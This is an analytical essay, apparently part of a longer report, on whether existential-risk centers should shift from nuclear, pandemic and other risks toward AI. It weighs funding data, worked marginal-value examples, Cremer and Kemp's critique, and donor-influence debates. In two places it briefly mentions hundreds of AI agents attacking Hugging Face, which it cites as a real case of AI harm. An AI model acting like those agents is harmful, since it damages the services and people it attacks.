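Several organizations with broad mandates have focused more narrowly on AI, even as critics ask the centers to broaden their work. 80,000 Hours did so in 2025 because it thought AGI might arrive by 2030. EA Funds is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund. The new fund will mainly support technical AI safety and AI governance, and for now will support biosecurity and nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI. It expects a lot of philanthropic money to arrive soon and wants to fund new organizations early so that the field can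 absorb it.

The critic thinks more money makes each new AI project less valuable, while EA Funds thinks the money will do little good unless somebody first creates organizations that can use it. EA Funds may be right about the next year or two, since grantmakers describe a shortage of staff and projects. But if it succeeds and the new organizations do similar work to the centers, the case for the centers' own AI research will weaken.

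The Future of Life Institute still lists biotechnology and nuclear weapons among its focus areas, but its home page leads with AI, and its recent projects include an AI safety index and a declaration on AI. In the institute's 2024 annual report, its leaders wrote that rapid AI development had confirmed their warnings about relying on companies' voluntary commitments. They also took partial credit for the European Union's AI law. These claims support the view that advocacy on AI is urgent and can succeed, but they don't imply that the other risks have become smaller.

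The Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent suffering on a vast scale, also has two research agendas on AI. One is about how undesirable personas emerge in language models, and the other is about how to keep AI systems out of catastrophic conflicts. The organization calls this a clarification of its focus, so it may be a smaller change than the others.

None of these organizations is a multidisciplinary research center. A grantmaker can change its focus by funding different applicants, whereas a center might have to replace a biologist with an engineer. These organizations' decisions still affect the centers. When a funder or careers service stops supporting work outside AI, that work becomes both more neglected and harder to fund.

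### Would donors pay for a return to neglected risks?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, gave $34.33 million in 2025. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 86% went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. The remaining $2 million or so covered everything else, including fertility, longevity, forecasting, mathematics and all other catastrophic risks. These shares depend on who applied as well as on what the funder wanted, but they give a center little reason to expect that it could replace AI grants with grants for volcano research.

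Coefficient Giving has a fund for work outside its AI and biosecurity funds. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* reports more than 250 grants worth over $400 million, an average of about $1.6 million each. The fund supports academic research, fellowships and career development, so it could suit the centers' teaching. But Coefficient says it focuses primarily on AI and biological engineering, so much of the $400 million may have paid for more people to work on those two fields.

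Some donors do support the broader work. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, runs a catastrophic risks fund whose stated aims are to make catastrophes less likely, limit their effects and spot new risks. Founders Pledge says that in 2025 it paid two research organizations to study how to end a nuclear war once deterrence has failed. It also backs Global Shield, which promotes government action on catastrophic risks in general.

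Governments want cross-risk analysis too. Founders Pledge reports that the research organization RAND published an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks, which became the basis for the Department of Homeland Security's report to Congress. A small center can criticize or add to such an assessment, but the centers face competition from RAND even in the work that suits them best.

CSER's experience shows how much a single donor can matter. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) describes a $1 million grant and explains that the institute's support had allowed CSER to create a five-year director's post. Without it, CSER could not have recruited its choice, Matthew Connelly. The money went to a broad research center, but the donor now gives most of its public attention to AI.

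Donors can also fund only the parts of a center's work they like. *A primer and some reflections on recent CSER work* explains that large institutional funders often restrict their money to a particular theme or risk, and that some individual donors have done the same. If most of the available money is for AI, such grants can gradually turn a broad center into an AI center without anyone there deciding that AI deserves more attention.

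FHI's early years show that a center can find other funding, though with drawbacks. By Sandberg's figures, 60% of its funding from 2005 to 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. The European Research Council later granted €2 million for a project on decision-making under deep uncertainty, which matters for every risk. But for much of this early period FHI could afford only a few researchers, who sometimes had to work on less important subjects to bring in money. Sandberg concluded that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large grant.

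Losing donors can change a center's best choice. In the invented example, the center should move to cross-risk work if one such paper is worth more than 1.33 AI papers. If moving costs it half its budget, it can write only 1.5 cross-risk papers a year, so each must be worth more than 4/1.5 ≈ 2.67 AI papers. The world would lose less than the center, because the donors would probably give the money to another AI group. Still, a director who expects to lay off half the staff has a good reason to move slowly and find new donors first.

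Research that combines AI with other risks may offer a way around this problem. The Federation of American Scientists' grant and EA Funds' new rules both suggest that donors will pay for research on nuclear or biological risks when it also involves AI. Some of this research clearly needs AI expertise, such as a study of how AI might affect nuclear early warning. But centers should be careful not to add AI just to attract funding for projects that don't need it, such as a plan to grow seaweed after a volcanic eruption.

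### Mixed expertise as insurance

A center that keeps experts on several risks can respond when one of them suddenly becomes urgent. FHI's biosafety team noticed the coronavirus outbreak in early 2020 and warned colleagues to prepare to work from home. FHI researchers then set up the Epidemic Forecasting Project, which gave several governments tailored policy analysis and reached 10,000 users a day, according to Sandberg.

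But a center can't always use its expertise. Jan Kulveit, who led a COVID-19 forecasting project at FHI, wanted to expand it to cover the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. Ough reports that donors offered the money, but the university found it too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit planned to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

An invented example shows when this insurance is worth its cost. In an ordinary year, a pandemic specialist does 80% as much good as an extra AI researcher would. In a year when a new pandemic begins, the specialist does as much good as five AI researchers. If p is the yearly chance of a new pandemic, the specialist is the better choice when

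0.8 × (1 − p) + 5 × p > 1,

which means that p must be above 4.8%, or about once every 21 years. If the specialist does only twice as much good as an AI researcher in a pandemic year, p must be above 17%, and the insurance probably costs too much.

How much good the specialist would do depends on whether other people could quickly take up the work. In *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues found signs that many can. They searched a database, found 3,437 documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk, and grouped them by shared references. In 2020, the number of new documents on pandemics rose, while the number on each other topic fell or stayed the same. They suggest that researchers had moved from other risks to pandemics.

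If researchers can switch that fast, a center has less need to keep a specialist in every risk. But a count of documents doesn't show how good the newcomers' work was, and some of them may have studied pandemics before. The total number of documents also fell that year, possibly because some researchers were busy with the pandemic outside academia. Jehn and colleagues found that AI was the largest topic in the field, with climate change a close second, so plenty of people could probably return to AI if a center let its AI specialists go. But many of them would lack the technical skills or contacts that current AI work needs.

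Nuclear expertise may be harder to recover. People learn much of it over many years of working on treaties and weapons, and Amadae's remark about the generation that has gone suggests the field is already short of people with that experience. CSER's free textbook can pass on some of that generation's knowledge. A center that wants to advise governments during a nuclear crisis also needs experienced staff before the crisis begins.

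## Critics who reject neglectedness as the test

Comparing the value of an extra dollar for AI with that of an extra dollar for another risk requires someone to decide how likely each catastrophe is and how much it would matter. Some critics think that too few people, with too much in common, have been making those decisions. They think a more careful count of who spends what cannot settle which risks a center should study.

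### A criticism from FHI and CSER

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp, then at CSER, criticize their own field. They argue that the study of existential risk grew out of an unusual set of moral beliefs, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism with total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest possible sum of well-being, and with strong longtermism, the view that concern for the far future should sometimes determine what people do now.

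These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. By Bostrom's definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible control over nature. A nuclear war that kills everyone next year is therefore in the same category as a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers favored consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men. These surveys are evidence that the beliefs are rare, but they don't show that everyone at existential-risk centers holds them, because neither survey covered the centers' staff.

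Cremer and Kemp also criticize the field's methods. Researchers often ask whether one hazard could kill everyone, and they think this favors AI because so little is known about it. Nobody can rule out every story in which AI causes extinction, whereas climate scientists have enough data to make many such stories about warming look unlikely. Disaster specialists also study who is exposed to a hazard, how vulnerable they are and how they respond. A moderate volcanic eruption could cause a global disaster if it cut off critical infrastructure, but most books on existential risk discuss only the largest eruptions.

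A center that accepted these criticisms would keep a broad program regardless of the marginal calculations, because it wouldn't trust the weights used in them. An example with partly invented numbers shows how much those weights depend on values. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone this century. Suppose also that nuclear war has a 40% chance of happening and that, if it happens, it would kill half of humanity and have a 1 in 400 chance of ruining humanity's future.

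| What counts as the loss | AI | Nuclear war | Importance of AI relative to nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's long-term future | 10% | 40% × 1/400 = 0.1% | 100 |
| Lives of people alive at the time | 10% | 40% × 50% = 20% | 0.5 |

The first row reproduces Ord's estimates for the two risks. If the risks are equally tractable and private nuclear funding is at its 2014–2020 average, AI has to be about 21 times as important as nuclear risk for the next dollar to do as much good in either field. Someone who cares about the long-term future should therefore give to AI safety, and someone who counts only deaths should give to nuclear work, although they agree on every probability.

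The best reply is that a center cannot avoid choosing weights. If it divides its staff equally among four risks, it has in effect decided that one more researcher would do about as much good on any of them. That may be sensible, but it is harder to challenge if nobody has written down the reasons. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to state their assumptions openly, so they could accept explicit weights as long as more people had a say in them.

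Nor does worrying about AI require any of the three beliefs. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was far below the experts'. In a world of 8 billion people, it still implies an expected

8 billion × 0.0038 ≈ 30 million deaths,

which is more than the 20 million or so that COVID-19 probably caused. Cremer and Kemp distrust calculations that multiply enormous stakes by tiny, uncertain probabilities. They mention Bostrom's claim that even the smallest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives. But a chance of about 1 in 260 isn't tiny in that sense, and they accept that most moral views would want to avoid extinction.

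Events have also weakened their point about speculation. In 2021, they could describe dangerous AI as a system nobody had built, but hundreds of AI agents have since attacked Hugging Face. That is far from extinction, but it gives researchers a real case to study.

It isn't clear that the public would choose a broad program. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, observed that the warning was old and that people had only now become frightened enough to believe it. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, cites polling that suggests AI grew more important to the public in one week of September 2026 than it had in the previous year. A panel of citizens asked to set a center's priorities that month might well have wanted more work on AI. The same panel might have chosen pandemics in 2020, so a center that followed public opinion closely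 would keep having to retrain its staff.

Cremer and Kemp make a stronger case for changing what the centers do about AI. They observe that people in the field often propose banning dangerous research in biology but seldom in AI. *The Precipice*, for example, recommended research on making advanced AI systems safe. Many in the field considered it infeasible to stop a powerful technology. Cremer and Kemp reply that a 1976 treaty against using environmental modification as a weapon seems to have ended most research on the subject. One treaty is weak evidence, especially since AI is far more profitable than modifying the weather for war. But historians and lawyers at a small center could study when such bans have worked and how to involve the public in deciding whether AI needs one.

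Cremer and Kemp's argument also supports studying risks together. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) similarly reports, from the federation's own project, that AI changes the speed, scale and interaction of existing risks. This is a reason for a center to study both AI and the other risks. Cremer and Kemp's argument favors moving researchers from AI to nuclear war only if the center also changes what it counts as a loss, as in the second row of the table.

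### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Other critics object to the warnings themselves. In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, argued that putting hypothetical extinction above existing harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs, diverts money and lawmakers' attention. Critics described in a summary posted by IFP (2026), a news digest at New York University, say AI companies have a motive to encourage talk of an apocalypse, because it makes their products sound powerful, raises their share prices and suggests that only they can build the technology responsibly.

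Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, compares AI regulation to drone safety in an imaginary country. The country ignores experienced aviation engineers, who worry about drones hitting passenger jets, and pays young graduates to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The comparison makes a fair point about expertise, because people who have regulated other technologies know things that AI researchers don't. It describes the danger less well, because it likens the threat from AI to an imaginary one, even though the attack on Hugging Face had happened two months before Greenwood published it.

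In late 2023, one analyst tested whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms. The analyst, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the people who fear extinction, used that spring's surge in attention as a natural experiment and looked at five indicators.

| Indicator | What happened | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | President Biden's order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, but three of the four roundtables on risk at the British summit concerned existential risk | A few events with different purposes |
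| Google searches | Interest rose in 11 of 14 present harms, organizations and advocates | Interest in AI as a whole was also changing |
| Twitter followers | Advocates who focus on present harms gained followers at least as fast as before | Followers are a poor measure of influence |
| Grants | The Ford Foundation's support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $114,000 a year under a 2021 grant to $443,000 a year under an August 2023 grant | Foundations may take months to change their plans |
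| Environmentalism | Air pollution's share of deaths worldwide fell over three decades, while concern about climate change grew | It might have fallen faster otherwise |

The analyst also used a statistical model to separate interest in extinction from interest in AI generally. Interest in extinction had no clear effect on interest in 10 of the 14 search topics. More interest in extinction went with slightly less interest in copyright and AI ethics, but with more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League and in the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI companies. The largest effects were fairly small, at 0.3 or 0.4 standard deviations.

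These results are reliable only if nothing outside the model affected both kinds of interest. That is doubtful, because newspaper articles about AI often quote both someone who fears extinction and someone who thinks such fears are a distraction. Such an article would raise interest in both camps even if they were competing for space. The analyst admitted that each indicator was weak by itself and concluded only that together they gave some reason to think present harms had not lost out so far.

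The data also end only a few months after the surge. Ten American foundations announced over $200 million for work on present harms in November 2023, but they gave no timetable. Nobody can observe how much attention present harms would have received without the extinction warnings.

Both sides of this debate now accuse each other of distraction. In September 2026 the Trump administration attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that critics saw the attack as a distraction from growing public concern about AI risk. As the analyst pointed out, the two sides would have little left to argue about if they agreed on how large each danger was.

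The charge that existential risk distracts from AI's present harms gives an existential-risk center little reason to do more or less work on AI. Unfair hiring software does real damage, but it doesn't threaten civilization, and other organizations are better placed to deal with it. Some subjects involve both present harms and existential risk. A government that uses AI to watch its citizens harms them now and may also be hard to remove later, so a center that studies concentrated power can work with people who have documented present abuses.

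In July 2023 four researchers made a different version of the argument, which bears more directly on the centers. They wrote in *Noema* that making extinction from AI a global priority would probably distract people from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They reasoned that people have limited attention and copy one another in deciding where to direct it. The analyst's indicators covered only the harms of AI, so they neither support nor refute this claim.

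The *Noema* argument seems more plausible within existential-risk philanthropy than among the general public. A newspaper can gain readers by covering AI, but a donor with a fixed budget who gives more to AI safety has to give less to something else. A careers service with a fixed staff, such as 80,000 Hours, faces the same tradeoff. If the argument holds there, it supports keeping some of the centers' staff on nuclear war and pandemics.

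### A few donors and an apparent consensus

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump, claimed that wealthy effective altruists had manufactured public distrust of AI. He called their network the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who had documented hundreds of groups that advocate strictly regulating or halting advanced AI. She traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. By her count, they had given more than $1 billion to study or reduce existential risk from AI. In October 2026 she put the total at $2.879 billion.

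People in the field would be unlikely to dispute a sum of that size. 80,000 Hours' own best guess for all donations to AI safety is higher, at a little under $5 billion. They also don't deny that the money comes from few people, and one funder supplied well over half of it through 2024. Cremer and Kemp had complained about this concentration years earlier. They noted, for example, that Elon Musk sat on CSER's advisory board and that the Future of Life Institute began with $10 million from him.

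A single funding total can cover very different kinds of work. Money to "study or reduce" a risk could support a mathematician, a university fellowship or a campaign to ban large AI models, and only the campaign is an obvious attempt to change public opinion. Even the label "AI risk" can be too broad. Open Philanthropy had made $196 million in grants for potential risks from AI by December 2021, but Cremer and Kemp pointed out that not all of that money concerned existential risk.

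Weiss-Blatt also thinks the donors have bought credibility for a baseless idea. She described the fear of extinction as an "extreme ideology" in her Techdirt article *2023*, a review of what she called the year of AI panic. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), she criticized a documentary for presenting Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, alongside the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. She thought this gave two very unequal positions the same weight.

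Donors can't plausibly have paid for all the worry about AI, because the people who worry include Geoffrey Hinton, who doesn't owe his scientific standing to effective altruists, and many of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. There also isn't much of a consensus to explain, since the experts and the superforecasters disagreed widely.

Donors can influence opinion by choosing whom to employ, and people who already fear AI are the most likely to apply. Five hundred worried AI safety researchers are therefore much weaker evidence of danger than five hundred worried chemists would be. The field also gets few chances to discover its mistakes, because nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a grant prevented. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, list a lack of feedback loops among the field's challenges.

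Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving and was once a bit skeptical of its interest in AI, told Semafor in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that its early bets on AI had "aged really well". He is judging his own organization, but the bets were public, and AI has become powerful much as the donors expected. No one yet knows whether it will become as dangerous as they feared.

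Some of the donors also have money in AI, and Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily invested in it. Such investments wouldn't obviously make them exaggerate the danger, because a ban on large models would cost an investor a lot of money. The investments would give them more reason to favor research that makes AI safer to sell over campaigns to stop it. But Weiss-Blatt reports that money for groups that want AI halted came from the same circle of donors, so any such preference can't be very strict.

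Defenders often answer that AI companies spend far more on building AI than donors spend on warning about it. They are right about the amounts, since the roughly $117 billion that Anthropic alone expected to raise in November 2026 is about 40 times Weiss-Blatt's total. But this barely answers a complaint about who influences opinion. Spending on politics is a better comparison, because money for chips and engineers doesn't pay for arguments about extinction.

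AI companies are on both sides of the election spending over regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the committee had gone a quarter without a new donation, and that committees favoring AI safety had become a major source of election money. White, who tracks the industry's election spending in a newsletter, found both sides spending in one New York congressional primary. A group in the Leading the Future network spent $6.3 million against Alex Bores, a candidate who favored regulating technology, and a group backed by Anthropic spent about $3.5 million supporting him.

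These figures also complicate the theory that AI companies spread fear to escape regulation. Some of the industry's richest backers have paid to oppose the people who warn about AI, while Anthropic has paid to support those people, perhaps because it believes the warnings or because strict rules would suit a company known for caution.

To find out who was promoting the case against AI safety groups online, Johnston used AI tools to collect over 10,000 tweets and sort them into nine lines of attack. All nine spiked immediately after an Anthropic employee's widely read resignation in September 2026. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or its political groups, though others had no known connection. Johnston concedes that AI safety groups are also well funded and deserve scrutiny. Because Johnston searched for accounts that promoted the criticism, the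 results can't show how much of the public's skepticism came from the industry.

If the donors have pushed estimates of AI risk too high, AI should get less weight in the allocation rule. But many estimates of the other risks come from the same small circle, which also funds work on pandemics. If a center thinks all of these estimates are twice as high as they should be, it should halve them all, which leaves the comparison between AI and pandemics unchanged. The criticism is a reason to favor other risks only if the donors' influence has raised the estimates for AI more than the rest. This is possible because AI gets most of their money, but a list of grants cannot show it.

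Criticism of the donors therefore supports changing who funds the centers and who checks their estimates more than it supports changing which risks they study. A center could publish its funders' investments in AI and ask forecasters with no stake in the results to review its estimates for every risk. It could also hire a few people who think the danger from AI is small. They would cost little compared with a new research program, and they might notice an error that the rest of the staff have a reason to overlook.
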